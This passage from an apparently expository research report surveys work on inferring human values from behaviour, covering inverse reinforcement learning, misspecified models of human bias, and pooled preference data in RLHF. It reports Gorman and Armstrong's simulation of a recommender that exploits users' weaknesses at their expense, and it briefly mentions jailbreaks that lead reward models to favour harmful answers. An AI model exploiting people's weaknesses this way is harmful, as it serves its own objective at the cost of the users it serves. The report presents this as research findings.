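Knowing the person's bias does not always solve the problem either. In *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate study people who discount the future in ways that can make them reverse their plans. They add a resolute planner, who sticks to her original plan, to the naive and sophisticated planners described earlier. Suppose that joining a gym has a utility of −1 for someone, a workout at the next step has a utility of −16, and the benefit at the step after that has a utility of 30. With hyperbolic discounting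 and k at 1 per step, the plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 at the start. Once she has joined, working out is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1. A naive planner joins and never works out, a sophisticated one doesn't join, and a resolute one joins and works out.

They then suppose that the observer knows which kind of planner the woman is, how steeply she discounts, how often she slips, and everything she would do in one environment. In an example with invented numbers, she can stay at home, which is worth 0, or walk to a café and order soup or salad one step later. With k at 1, a meal is worth half as much to her while she is still at home as it is once she reaches the café.

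| | Walk | Soup | Salad | Trip for soup, as she sees it at home | Trip for soup, without discounting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| She loves the café but finds the walk hard | −4 | 6 | 5 | −4 + 6/2 = −1 | −4 + 6 = 2 |
| She doesn't mind the walk but gets nothing from the café | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 + 0/2 = −1 | −1 + 0 = −1 |

In both cases she sees the trip as 1 unit worse than staying at home, and once at the café she prefers soup to salad by 1 unit. She therefore behaves exactly the same way in both, including any slips. But if she loves the café, impatience is keeping her from something worthwhile, and an assistant should encourage her to go. If she gets nothing from it, she is right to stay at home.

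Lowering the value of every meal by 6 and raising the value of the walk by 3 cancel out, because she halves the value of meals when she is at home. An assistant that also halved them would make the same decision in both cases, but one that removes her discounting would not, so the ambiguity does harm precisely when the assistant tries to correct her bias. Skalse and Abate prove that, in almost any environment, every reward function has an alternative that produces the same behaviour but a different best policy, unless the assistant and the person discount the next step by the same fraction.

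Their proofs cover tasks that end within a fixed number of steps and let the reward for each action take any value. In practice, an observer can often narrow the possibilities. The earlier calculation limited how much Alice could like the café because it assumed that the doughnut's value was known and that the walk had no value of its own. Watching the same person in several environments, for instance with the café at different distances, can also help if the observer assumes that soup is worth the same to her in all of them.

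*From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) considers someone who repeatedly chooses between options that either succeed or fail, while an observer sees the choices but not the results. Suppose 40 per cent of the meals at a restaurant are good, but a customer remembers half of the bad ones as good. He then remembers 70 per cent of the meals as good (0.4 + 0.5 × 0.6). If his memory distorts every restaurant's record in this way, he will choose exactly as a customer with an accurate memory would in a town where the restaurants were as good as he remembers. The observer cannot tell the two customers apart by watching, however long he watches, but he might learn more by intervening.

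Suppose the observer can arrange for a customer to get one bad meal after another. A customer with an accurate memory will eventually go elsewhere, but one with confirmation bias, who discounts evidence against what he already believes, may keep coming back. Biechy and colleagues prove that a limited run of forced failures can identify this bias as reliably as the observer likes, provided the customer was confident enough to begin with. The test can fail for biases that don't depend on what the customer believes. For example, a customer who forgets some good meals but remembers every bad one correctly will react to the bad meals just as an unbiased customer would.

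This is consistent with Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, which holds even if the observer knows a person's whole policy. An intervention only reveals more of that policy. The test works because Biechy and colleagues assume that the customer wants good meals. Without that assumption, a customer who keeps going back for bad meals might simply like them.

### Assumptions that could break the tie

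Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs normative assumptions about what counts as a value or an error, and that no observation of behaviour can supply them. Shah and colleagues used one such assumption when they assumed that people plan nearly perfectly, and another when they gave their software some tasks with known rewards.

Armstrong and Mindermann compare the problem to David Hume's point that no set of facts implies what ought to be done. *The Specification Trap* (2025) makes the same comparison and considers the reply that one could adopt a theory of value and use data only to estimate its parameters. It argues that choosing the theory is already a value judgement, even when the theory says only that human values take the form of a utility function. This is correct, but it doesn't make the project hopeless, because anyone who calls another person's choice a mistake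 makes some judgement of this kind. The gap may also be narrower than Hume's, because what a person values could be a fact about her mind even if her behaviour doesn't reveal it.

How a person reaches a decision can reveal values that the decision itself does not. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker player with a strong hand who stays in against a confident opponent. She may want his money, or she may be attracted to him and want him to win. If she decided by working out the odds from the cards, she probably expected to win and wants the money. If she decided by reading his confidence, she probably expected to lose and wants to please him.

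An observer who knows the whole process behind a behaviour still has to know what each part of it means. Armstrong makes this point with a machine that presses one button until an outsider presses a switch, and then presses another button instead. Its whole program is known and fits in a sentence. The machine may want to press its original button, in which case the switch works like forced brain surgery. It may always have wanted to press the other button, in which case the switch frees it from a social obligation. Or the switch may change which button it enjoys pressing. Neither the program nor a brain contains labels that would settle such questions.

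One proposed assumption is that expressed regret is accurate. In *Normative assumptions*, a post on regret, Armstrong imagines someone who receives either a sword or an iPhone at random. She says she is happy if she gets the sword and unhappy if she gets the iPhone. This behaviour alone doesn't show which she prefers, because she might just enjoy saying those words. An observer who assumes that her regret is accurate can conclude that she values the sword more.

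He still can't conclude that she is rational. She might want the sword, want to lie about it, and be so bad at getting what she wants that she tells the truth. But if she also makes an effort to get the sword, this explanation has to become more complicated, because she would have to be good at getting swords and bad at lying. Given the assumption about regret, simplicity can now help him choose between the explanations.

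Regret is sometimes misleading, however. People hide it from a relative who has just given them a present, and someone who regretted every choice would reveal nothing about their values. An AI that relied on regret alone might also try to stop people from feeling it, whatever else happened to them. The observer needs to know when regret is sincere, and a list of all the exceptions could be as complicated as the biases the observer set out to identify.

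Another option is to assume that people's statements about their values are true. Armstrong's companion post, also called *Normative assumptions*, considers how to deal with lies and self-deception. Researchers could train software on statements that people have labelled true or false, but the labels are also human statements. If a man's claim that he isn't prejudiced is unreliable, so is his assurance that he is telling the truth. Asking other people to label his claims replaces his biases with theirs.

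Armstrong therefore suggests starting with the emotions and stories that people use to make sense of themselves, and interpreting their answers in that light. He illustrates this with three versions of a sale. In the first, a buyer offers more after hearing a high but irrelevant number. In the second, she offers more if the seller compliments her than if the seller insults her. The third is the same as the second, except that she knows the exchange will be broadcast. The pattern is similar each time, but Armstrong calls the effect of the number a bias and the reaction to public treatment perfectly rational, with the reaction to the private compliment somewhere in between. People think pride and reputation are worth caring about, unlike random numbers.

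Shared human judgement is a third possible assumption. People often agree about when someone has made a mistake, as they did about the diners in the experiments of Evans and colleagues. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that people must already share some normative assumptions, since behaviour alone cannot produce such agreement. An AI could learn to judge as people do, but it would also learn their disagreements and blind spots, including the cultural differences and changes of mind that Armstrong and Mindermann cite to support their conjecture. Shared judgement is most useful where nearly everyone agrees, as with the random number, and least useful for the smoker, whose friends may disagree about whether he is weak or simply likes cigarettes.

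### What would settle the question

The theorem and the sign flip show that behaviour alone is not enough, but it is unclear how much an observer has to assume. The observer could exclude the three degenerate pairs by assuming that people have values, usually satisfy them better than random behaviour would, and sometimes make mistakes. Armstrong expects other pairs that are nearly as bad to take their place, so the observer would have to keep adding assumptions, eventually writing out the right answer by hand. If Kokotajlo's hypothesis is right, a few assumptions might be enough.

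Nobody can test this directly, because no general method exists for finding the shortest program. But researchers could train compact models to predict people's behaviour and check whether some part of each model functions like a set of values. Such a part should stay the same when a person is tired, tempted or misinformed, and should predict what she chooses when she is none of these. Finding it repeatedly in models of different designs would support Kokotajlo's view. If compact models predicted people well without such a part, that would support Armstrong's conjecture.

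Researchers could also test whether the proposed assumptions agree with one another. They could infer one person's values separately from her regrets, from what she says in private, and from what her friends call her mistakes. If the results matched, an assistant could use any of them without much risk of choosing the wrong one. If they differed, the differences would show where someone has to decide which to trust. Matching results could still be wrong, because all three sources might reflect the same upbringing. A woman whose family taught her to despise idleness may regret her days off, say in private that she should work harder, and have friends who agree.

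## How accurate a model of human error has to be

Every method of inferring values relies on a model of how people choose, and that model will differ in places from how they really choose. Researchers call this mismatch misspecification. If small mismatches caused only small mistakes about values, researchers could improve the model gradually and expect an assistant to improve too. But if a small mismatch can cause a large mistake, a more accurate model may be no safer than a less accurate one.

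### How a wrong model misleads

In a 2017 post, Steinhardt and Evans list three things an observer can get wrong about a person: what she is able to do, what she knows, and what she is planning. If he thinks she could have done something that was impossible for her, he will conclude that she dislikes it. If she takes a drug that doesn't work, she may believe it works, have picked up the wrong pill, or want its side effects. If she keeps forgetting her password, he may infer that she enjoys resetting it.

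Their main example is a woman who has nine days to do a tedious task, such as writing a paper. Doing the task has a disutility of 1 for her, and the observer wants to know how much she values the finished paper. She does it on the last day. A perfect planner would do it on the first day or never, because there is nothing to gain by waiting.

Steinhardt and Evans tried two behavioural models on this record. The first assumed that she plans well apart from random slips. After six days of waiting, it gave a very confident estimate that the paper was worth less to her than the effort, so an assistant using this model might have cancelled the paper on day seven. When she finally wrote it, the whole record was explained in the model as randomness, and the estimate went back to roughly where it had started. The second model allowed for hyperbolic discounting, and it never gave a confident estimate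 that she didn't care.

Checking a model's predictions can fail to expose a bad model when people work towards distant goals. Suppose someone spends 99 days on a boring task in order to achieve something important on day 100. A model on which he enjoys boring tasks will predict 99 of the 100 days correctly. A model that includes his real goal, but wrongly predicts that he will take two days off, will get only 98 right. An observer who chooses the model that predicts better will therefore infer the wrong values.

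Steinhardt and Evans consider the reply that a model with the right goal should also predict finer details, such as which parts of a task a person does most carefully. They answer with an example from linguistics. Linguists hold that sentences have a tree structure, yet simpler models that treated a sentence as a string of words predicted the next word better than models built on trees, contrary to what researchers expected. A model can therefore be closer to the truth about the underlying process and still predict less well.

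### Biases as changes to one equation

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, measured how much damage a wrong model does. They began with the Bellman equation, which describes perfect planning:

V(s) = max over a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) × [R(s, a, s′) + γ × V(s′)]

V(s) is the value of being in situation s. To calculate it, a planner considers each action a and every situation s′ that might follow. She adds the immediate reward R to the value of the next situation, reduced by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. She averages these totals using the probabilities P, and picks the action with the highest average. Chan and colleagues produced eight biases by changing one part of the equation at a time:

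| Part of the equation | What the biased planner does instead |
|---|---|
| Picking the best action | Picks better actions more often, but not always (Boltzmann) |
| Probabilities | Thinks outcomes are more certain, or more random, than they are |
| Probabilities | Overrates the chance of good outcomes, or of bad ones |
| Reward | Feels large gains and losses less than in proportion, and weighs losses differently from gains |
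| Adding present and future | Cares about the most intense moment instead of the total |
| Discounting | Discounts too steeply, looks only a few steps ahead, or discounts hyperbolically (three separate biases) |

They tested these on 20 random decision problems, each with 10 situations and 2 actions. Three situations had unknown rewards, each with four possible values, which gave 64 possible reward functions. A simulated person acted for up to 30 steps. The observer started by treating all 64 reward functions as equally likely, updated by Bayes' rule, and scored well if the true one ended up with a high probability.

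When the observer assumed Boltzmann choice and the person had some other bias, he did very badly, sometimes worse than if he had ignored her behaviour and kept his starting guess. The hiker from an earlier section shows how this can happen. She looks only two bends ahead, so she takes the path with a view worth 3 and misses a waterfall worth 8. Suppose the observer knows what the view is worth and thinks the waterfall is equally likely to be worth 8 or 2. Under the Boltzmann formula with a coefficient of 1, she would choose the view 0.7 per cent of the time if the waterfall were worth 8, and 73 per cent of the time if it were worth 2. After watching a single walk, he lowers the probability that the waterfall is worth 8, its true value, from 50 per cent to less than 1 per cent.

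More encouragingly, when the observer knew the bias exactly, seven of the eight biases could make a person's values easier to infer than a perfect planner's. The exception was the bias in how people feel gains and losses. The other seven helped only at some strengths, and extreme versions often made inference harder.

The driving example shows why. A simulated driver is about to merge, and the observer wants to know which of four sets of preferences she has, including how much she cares about speed. If she plans seven steps ahead, she merges between two other cars whatever her preferences are, so her driving reveals almost nothing about them. If she plans only three or five steps ahead, she merges unless she cares a lot about speed, in which case she mistakenly swerves off the road to overtake the car in front. The observer can therefore infer from the swerve that she cares a lot about speed.

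The scores that Chan and colleagues report imply that the observer typically gave the driver's true preferences a probability of 50 per cent when she planned three steps ahead, 44 per cent for five steps, and 25 per cent for seven, which is no better than guessing among the four possibilities. The practical benefit of watching a short-sighted driver was smaller, because acting on badly mistaken values did not reduce the reward much in this task. With a second inference method, software acting on the inferred preferences earned 94 to 98 per cent of the possible reward after watching the short-sighted drivers, and 86 per cent after watching the far-sighted one.

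Chan and colleagues also tested observers whose models were only roughly right. An observer who knew the kind of bias but not its strength often did much better than one who used the Boltzmann model. An observer also did better if he knew that the person was short-sighted but was wrong about how, for instance if he assumed steep discounting when she actually looked a fixed number of steps ahead. This suggests that psychologists can help by identifying the main biases, even before they can measure them precisely. But every person in the study was simulated and had only one bias. Real people have several, and the study does not show how well an observer would do if he allowed for one and missed the rest.

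### When a small error can do unlimited damage

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) begins by proving that, in general, a small error in the model of a person's behaviour does not guarantee a small error in the inferred reward function. The theorem covers decisions with a continuous range of options, such as how far to turn a dial. For any behavioural model, any set of observations and any limit on the model's error, however strict, there is a possible person whose behaviour stays within that limit and whose most likely actions are the ones observed, but whose inferred reward function is badly wrong. The squared distance between her true and inferred rewards is more than half the largest distance possible.

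Suppose a woman likes dim light, and an observer assumes that she usually sets her dimmer switch close to the brightness she likes. His model leaves out her strong attraction to one very narrow strip of the dial near the bright end. Because the strip is so narrow, she rarely stops there, and the model is nearly right about how often she uses any wider part of the dial. But if the only setting he has seen is inside that strip, he will wrongly infer that she likes bright light.

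The example is contrived, as Hong and colleagues acknowledge about their proof, because the quirk has to lie exactly where the observer happened to look. They therefore asked what would rule such cases out. Their answer is a condition called strong log-concavity. If one plots the logarithm of the probability of an action against the unknown reward, the curve must bend downwards everywhere, by at least some fixed amount c. It then can't have two separate peaks. Under this condition,

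expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2 / c) × error in the behavioural model

Hong and colleagues define the model's error as the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far the predicted probabilities are from the real ones. They average it over the situations the person actually meets.

An example with invented numbers illustrates the bound. A woman values salad and doughnuts equally, but temptation adds 0.5 to the doughnut's appeal when she chooses. An observer who uses the Boltzmann formula with a coefficient of 1 and ignores temptation will infer that she values doughnuts 0.5 more than salad. The squared error in the inferred values is 0.25, and the model's error is 0.030. If temptation adds only 0.25, the squared error falls to 0.0625 and the model's error to 0.008, both about a quarter of what they were. The squared error therefore shrinks roughly in proportion to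 the model's error.

The condition fails when one action suits people with opposite tastes. Hong and colleagues give an example on a three-by-three grid, and a man's walk to dinner can illustrate the same problem. Let θ be how much he likes spicy food, from 0 to 10. One street leads to a curry house worth θ to him and a mild restaurant worth 10 − θ. Another leads to a café worth 6 to everyone. He takes the first street if θ is below 4 or above 6, and the second if it is in between. An observer who sees him take the first street could conclude that he likes mild food or that he likes spicy food, and a slight error in the model could decide which. Hong and colleagues warn that someone who relies on the bound where the condition fails could infer catastrophically wrong values without knowing it.

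The bound can also be too loose to help. For a person whose only bias is short-sightedness, the paper derives a limit on the model's error from the error in her discount factor. Its grid tests used five actions, a top reward of 3 and a discount factor of 0.98. If the person's real factor were 0.97, the formula would limit the model's error to 500, too high to exclude anything. The case for optimism therefore rests more on the paper's experiments than on the formula.

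In the grid tests, a simulated person could stop at a nearby square worth 1 or cross dangerous ground to a goal worth 3, and the observer had to infer the value of the goal. Some of the simulated people were short-sighted, and others underestimated how often they would slip. Hong and colleagues also used Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a pad. The observer had to infer the pad's location from simulated players who misjudged the power of their engines or had not finished learning the game. In every case, small errors in the observer's model of the person came with small errors in the inferred reward.

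Ten people then played a version of the lander game. They tended to underestimate gravity and crashed before they moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a network to imitate all ten and treated it as the true human policy. They mixed this network with a near-perfect player in different proportions and used each mixture as the observer's model. The closer the mixture was to the human policy, the better the observer located the pad.

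This is useful evidence that inference doesn't suddenly fail with one natural bias. But the observer had to infer only one number in each test, and mixing in more of the right answer is an unusually smooth way to improve a model. Progress might be less steady when psychologists correct one mistaken assumption but leave another in place.

### Which mistakes each model tolerates

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, reach much more pessimistic conclusions. They assume that the observer has unlimited data and ask which mistakes in the observer's model of human behaviour would still allow the right values to be inferred. The inferred reward function meets their weaker standard if it has the same best policies as the true one, and their stricter standard if it ranks all policies in the same order.

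A model that assumes perfect planning tolerates no mistakes about how people behave, even by the weaker standard. By that standard, the Boltzmann model works for anyone who takes every action at least occasionally and the best action most often, whatever the pattern of their slips. It fails for the woman who thinks salad is better but gives in to the doughnut 7 times in 10. By the stricter standard, the Boltzmann model tolerates only a wrong rationality coefficient, which rescales the rewards. A third common model assumes that people maximise their reward plus a bonus for acting unpredictably. By the stricter standard, it tolerates only a mistake about the size of that bonus.

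None of the three tolerates a wrong discount factor. Suppose a woman is considering an evening course. Enrolling costs her 85 in money and effort, the certificate a year later is worth 100, and she multiplies next year's rewards by 0.90. The course is therefore worth −85 + 90 = 5 to her. The observer sees from her behaviour that she values it at 5, but assumes a factor of 0.89. Many pairs of values would fit, including these:

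| | Enrolling | Certificate | Course at 0.89 | Course at 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her real values | −85 | 100 | 4 | 5 |
| First explanation | −84 | 100 | 5 | 6 |
| Second explanation | 895 | −1,000 | 5 | −5 |

With a discount factor of 0.89, both explanations fit her behaviour perfectly. The first is nearly right. According to the second, she loves enrolling and dreads the certificate, and at her real discount factor the course would leave her 5 worse off. An assistant that adopted the second explanation and later learned the right factor would talk her out of a course that is good for her. If the observer had used 0.90 from the start, every explanation that fitted would have valued the course at 5, so he could have picked any of them.

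Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, found that a nearly right discount factor does not guarantee nearly right values. In their 2023 paper, they had supposed that it would give them, but left the question for later work. In the 2024 paper, they measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that the functions rank all policies the same way and 1 means that they rank them in opposite ways. Almost any two reward functions are about 0.5 apart. They prove that any error in the discount factor, however small, can put the inferred reward function about 0.5 or more from the true one, so the inferred values might be no closer to the truth than values picked at random.

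The same holds for a small error about the effects of the person's actions. For example, she may be walking on ice while the observer is slightly wrong about how often she slides. He can then explain her steps by assigning huge rewards to some slides and huge penalties to others, which cancel out at the rate he assumes but not at the real one.

### Why the two sets of results differ

Hong and colleagues assume that exactly one reward function fits the data best. This rules out cases like the evening course, where two very different explanations fitted equally well. Skalse and Abate object that the assumption is false in most real cases. They also call log-concavity an opaque condition that Hong and colleagues leave mostly unexamined.

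The two pairs of results also use different measures of error. Suppose a woman values salad 0.1 more than doughnuts, and temptation adds 0.2 to the doughnut's appeal when she orders. With a coefficient of 1, the Boltzmann model predicts that she will order the doughnut 47.5 per cent of the time, but she orders it 52.5 per cent of the time. An observer using the model therefore infers that she values doughnuts 0.1 more than salad. This is a small squared error of 0.04 by Hong and colleagues' measure, but the largest possible error by Skalse and Abate's, because the inferred ranking of the two foods is reversed.

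Each measure is right for a different purpose. If the assistant decides only lunch, it will get every decision wrong, but if lunch is one of a thousand things it decides, she loses 0.1 a day on something she hardly cares about. Skalse and Abate designed their measure to ignore the size of the rewards, because doubling every reward doesn't change what a person should do. The measure therefore counts a mistake about someone who is nearly indifferent as heavily as one about someone with strong feelings.

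The remaining difference is that Skalse and Abate analyse worst cases, while Hong and colleagues test typical ones. Skalse and Abate count a model as unreliable if even one pair of reward functions leads to a large error, and they suggest a more probabilistic analysis as further work. In the tests by Hong and colleagues, the observer knew everything except one number, which ruled out explanations in which huge rewards and penalties cancel out. That probably helps explain why their results looked so good.

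A nearly right model may therefore be good enough if the observer has only a few quantities to infer and knows roughly how large they can be. Anyone who knows people would reject the idea that a woman dreads her certificate ten times as much as most people would welcome it. Skalse and Abate agree that excluding some reward functions in advance could avoid their negative results, but the observer must then be sure he has not excluded the true one. His knowledge of what people plausibly care about must also come from something other than the woman's behaviour.

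Watching people in more varied situations also helps, as it did with the café at different distances. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) cites work by Cao and colleagues showing that data from several environments can reduce the number of explanations that fit. Suppose the certificate takes two years instead of one. By her real values the course is now worth −85 + 81 = −4, and she will usually turn it down. On the second explanation it is worth about 103, and she would readily take it. Her refusal would rule that explanation out, provided she values the certificate the same whenever it comes.

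### Mistakes about which options a person had

An observer may understand a person's biases perfectly and still be wrong about which options she considered. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) describes a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts in flashy packaging because she didn't notice a cheaper, larger packet on the same shelf. An observer who thinks she compared the two will conclude that she prefers flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

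Such a mistake can even reverse the inferred preference. Suppose a woman in a village can take a two-hour bus or a three-hour bus, and she takes the faster one. An observer doesn't know about the three-hour bus and wrongly thinks she could have taken a 20-minute taxi or a one-hour train. She seems to him to have picked the slowest option, so he infers that she enjoys long journeys. If he had also known about the three-hour bus, he would have seen that she turned down a slower option, and his conclusion would have been weaker.

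Freedman and colleagues simulated mistakes like these on four grids, where a person showed a robot a route past patches of lava. For each kind of mistake, they drew 24 random pairs of lists, one with the person's real options and one with the options the robot assumed. They compared how well the robot did with each list. The table shows the average loss from using the assumed list instead of the real one.

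| Did the person have the best route? | What was wrong with the robot's list | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Left out some of her options | 0.04 |
| Yes | Added options she didn't have | −0.04 |
| Yes | Did both | −0.001 |
| No | Added options she didn't have | 0.23 |
| No | Did both | 2.06 |

The median loss was zero in every row, so the typical mistake did no harm. The average in the last row is high because of a few large losses, the largest of which was 24.7. These happened when the person's route was the worst on the robot's list, as with the two-hour bus. Freedman and colleagues also prove that the losses cancel out on average if the person would have made the same choice from either list and the observer is equally likely to mistake either list for the other.

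They suggest that the observer should err towards a long list, because he is less likely to leave out the bad options that she avoided. This reduces the risk of a reversal, but the observer can still go wrong, as he did with the peanuts, where his list was too long. The random lists also differ from real ones, which leave things out for a reason. In another test, the simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal, as people tend to when they hear the word "goal". She missed a better route that avoided the lava, and the robot's loss was 0.67.

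### The danger of knowing people's weaknesses too well

Gorman and Armstrong (2022) argue in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* that a more accurate model of human error can help a system exploit people as well as infer their values. A system with its own aims can use people's weaknesses to get what it wants from them without giving them anything of value.

They simulated a service that recommends one video a day out of 1,000 and earns a point if the user watches to the end. Five features of each video, such as genre and story, matter to what the user enjoys. Five others, such as cliffhangers, are tricks that work on some people. The chance that she finishes a video is

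exp(−(distance from her tastes)² − (distance from her weaknesses)²)

but its value to her, compared with doing something else, depends only on her tastes:

10 − 100 × (distance from her tastes)²

Suppose one video matches her weaknesses exactly and has a squared distance of 0.2 from her tastes. She will finish it 82 per cent of the time, and it leaves her 10 worse off. Another matches her tastes exactly and has a squared distance of 0.8 from her weaknesses. It leaves her 10 better off, but she will finish it only 45 per cent of the time. A service designed to maximise finished videos will recommend the first.

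On average across 150 simulated users, a service that had information about both their tastes and their weaknesses got them to finish about 77 per cent of its videos, and left them about 2.4 worse off each time. A service that always showed the video they would enjoy most got them to finish 46 per cent and left them about 3 better off. Gorman and Armstrong also tested services that started with only part of this information. One that had information only about weaknesses did the most harm at first, and one that had information only about tastes did the least.

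They conclude that an AI should learn people's values directly instead of learning their biases and working back to their values. Their own simulation casts some doubt on this remedy. The service that started out knowing only people's tastes later learned their weaknesses by watching them, and the harm it did rose towards that of the other services. A service that aimed at users' enjoyment protected them. Armstrong and Mindermann's proof also implies that an observer who infers values from behaviour can't ignore people's errors.

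The warning is stronger for systems that are still in development. Gorman and Armstrong expect programmers to add assumptions about human values one at a time and correct them as they go. Before they finish, a system might already be able to influence people while its model of their values is still wrong. A company that builds a detailed model of temptation to help people resist it also has to keep that model from sellers who would use it to exploit them.

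### Testing this on people

Chan and colleagues had good reason to simulate their subjects. A researcher can check an inferred value only if the true value is known, and it is unclear how far to trust what people say they value. Hong and colleagues, like Ghosal and colleagues, avoided this problem by giving their players a goal, but such games offer little temptation.

Two experiments from 2026, described earlier, suggest that the accuracy needed varies with the task. The rewards that Kim and colleagues inferred from behaviour on the road stayed consistent when they allowed for limited foresight, so those rewards seem to have depended little on the model of planning. Horter and colleagues' correction, by contrast, worked well only for biases that their judging model could usually detect.

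A better test would pay people according to values the experimenter sets, with ten or more unknown payoffs instead of one. Some of the money would be delayed by days or weeks to create real temptation. Researchers could fit many behavioural models to the same choices and record how well each model predicts them and how much money people would lose if an assistant acted on the values that model infers. Losses that shrank steadily as predictions improved would support the optimism of Hong and colleagues. If some of the best predictors still led to large losses, especially after the experimenter changed the delays, the worst cases that Skalse and Abate describe would be a practical problem.

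Theorists could work out how often those worst cases arise for values that people plausibly have. They could also find out which common biases satisfy log-concavity, so that an engineer could check whether the bound applies before relying on it.

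## Telling one person's errors from differences between people

So far this report has mostly considered an observer who watches one person at a time. Companies that train AI systems instead pool many people's answers, often without recording who gave which answer. When two answers conflict, someone may have made a mistake, or two people may want different things. An assistant should correct or ignore mistakes but respect differences in what people want.

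### How a pool can look irrational when nobody is

Suppose 100 people eat in a canteen every day. Fifty always take soup and fifty always take salad. If the canteen records their choices without names, the record looks like that of one customer who chooses by tossing a coin. An observer who fits the Boltzmann formula to it will find no difference in value between the dishes and conclude that nobody minds which one they get. If the canteen then serves only soup, it will disappoint the fifty people who always took salad.

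Pooling can also create cycles. Suppose three friends rank three films, from best to worst:

- Ann ranks them A, B, C;
- Bob ranks them B, C, A;
- Cat ranks them C, A, B.

Two of the three friends prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The majority's preferences form a cycle even though each friend's own preferences are consistent, which is known as the Condorcet paradox. A self-consistency filter applied to the pooled choices would try to remove one, but none of them is a mistake. No reward function can represent the majority's preferences, a problem that *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) examines for language models. Always showing the same film would hide the disagreement, a problem that *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) points out in methods that pick one winner.

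### Hidden context and the Borda count

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a person's answer but is missing from the learning software's data. This can be who the person is, what day it is, which instructions they received, or a lapse of attention, so the term covers both errors and differences between people.

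They proved that when context is hidden, standard preference learning ranks options by their Borda count, a score borrowed from a voting rule. If every pair is compared equally often, an option's Borda count is the average share of comparisons it wins against the other options. Suppose 55 per cent of people rank three options A, B, C and the other 45 per cent rank them B, C, A:

| | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average |
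|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| B | 0.45 | – | 1 | 0.725 |
| C | 0.45 | 0 | – | 0.225 |

B comes first, although a majority prefers A to B, because everyone prefers B to C. B may be a sensible compromise, but the people who built the software probably never decided to use this voting rule. People can also gain by misreporting their preferences under this rule. If the 55 per cent who favour A pretend to rank C above B, the averages become 0.55 for A, 0.5 for C and 0.45 for B, so A wins.

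The result also depends on which options the raters see, and more data would not remove this effect. If C makes up less than 10 per cent of the options drawn for comparison, A comes first instead. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, looked for the effect in 1,519 Pew Research Center survey questions, using values they estimated for groups of respondents. The Borda ranking changed in 20 per cent of the questions when they varied how often each answer was offered for comparison.

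Hidden context does little harm if it adds the same kind of random variation to every option, as independent slips do. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that in that case the learned ranking matches the ranking by average value. Differences between people are more dangerous because they can affect some options much more than others. In one of their examples, a chatbot advises students on applying to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about a grant for poorer students, so the chatbot learns to leave it out.

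Suppose that 80 per cent of students lose 1 unit each in wasted time by reading about the grant, while the other 20 per cent, who are poorer, gain 20 units each. Mentioning the grant is then worth 3.2 units per student on average. If the poorer students gain only 2 units each, the average is −0.4. In both cases, if everyone votes for what she prefers, the vote is 80 to 20 against mentioning the grant. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, in general, no method can recover the ranking by average value from such comparisons alone.

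### Detecting that something is missing

Their method, distributional preference learning, can still reveal that hidden context is affecting the answers. Ordinary preference learning gives each option a single value, while this method gives it a range of possible values, each with a probability. If an option wins about as often against excellent options as against poor ones, the software infers that its value varies a lot and gives it a wide range. It then calculates

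r² = variation between options / (variation between options + average variation within an option)

An r² of 1 means that the software sees everything that affects the answers. A lower figure means that more is hidden.

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the method on comparisons of chatbot responses. Some raters had picked the more helpful response and others the less harmful one. In one version of the method, r² was 0.89 for the helpfulness data, 0.77 for the harmlessness data, and 0.53 when the researchers mixed the two without labels.

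They also used the ranges to guard against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. A harmful answer can be very helpful, so its range is wide. The standard reward model scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 25.1 per cent of the jailbreak prompts. Judging each answer by a value near the bottom of its range cut that share to 13.4 per cent, while accuracy at judging helpfulness fell only from 68.2 to 66.2 per cent.

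But careless raters also widen the ranges. A low r² is therefore a reason to investigate, though the observer can't tell from it whether his raters disagree or are guessing.

### Estimating reliability along with values

An observer who knows who gave each answer can try to estimate how reliable each person is. The method in *Relatively Rational* assumes that everyone has the same values and differs only in the rationality coefficient. Suppose Anna chooses one response over another 9 times in 10, and Ben chooses it 3 times in 4. Their odds are 9 to 1 and 3 to 1, and ln 9 is twice ln 3, so the method gives Anna a coefficient twice Ben's. But if Ben cares less about the difference between the responses, the method will underestimate his rationality.

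Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, assume that each comparison has one true answer. In outline, their software works in a loop:

1. Estimate the true answer to each comparison from the raters' answers.
2. Estimate how reliable each rater is from how often she gives those answers.
3. Estimate the true answers again, relying more on the reliable raters.
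4. Repeat until the estimates settle.

The language model then learns less from comparisons on which reliable raters disagree. On a set of 10,461 comparisons by 227 raters, this raised one model's win rate on a test of difficult questions from 43.7 to 46.6 per cent. Most of the other models and training methods also improved. The software treated 29 per cent of comparisons as ties, up from 12 per cent, and left these out of training. Huang and colleagues describe the true answer as a statistical summary that need not be objectively correct. The tests compared the model's responses with those of older models, so they don't show how well it served raters with minority views.

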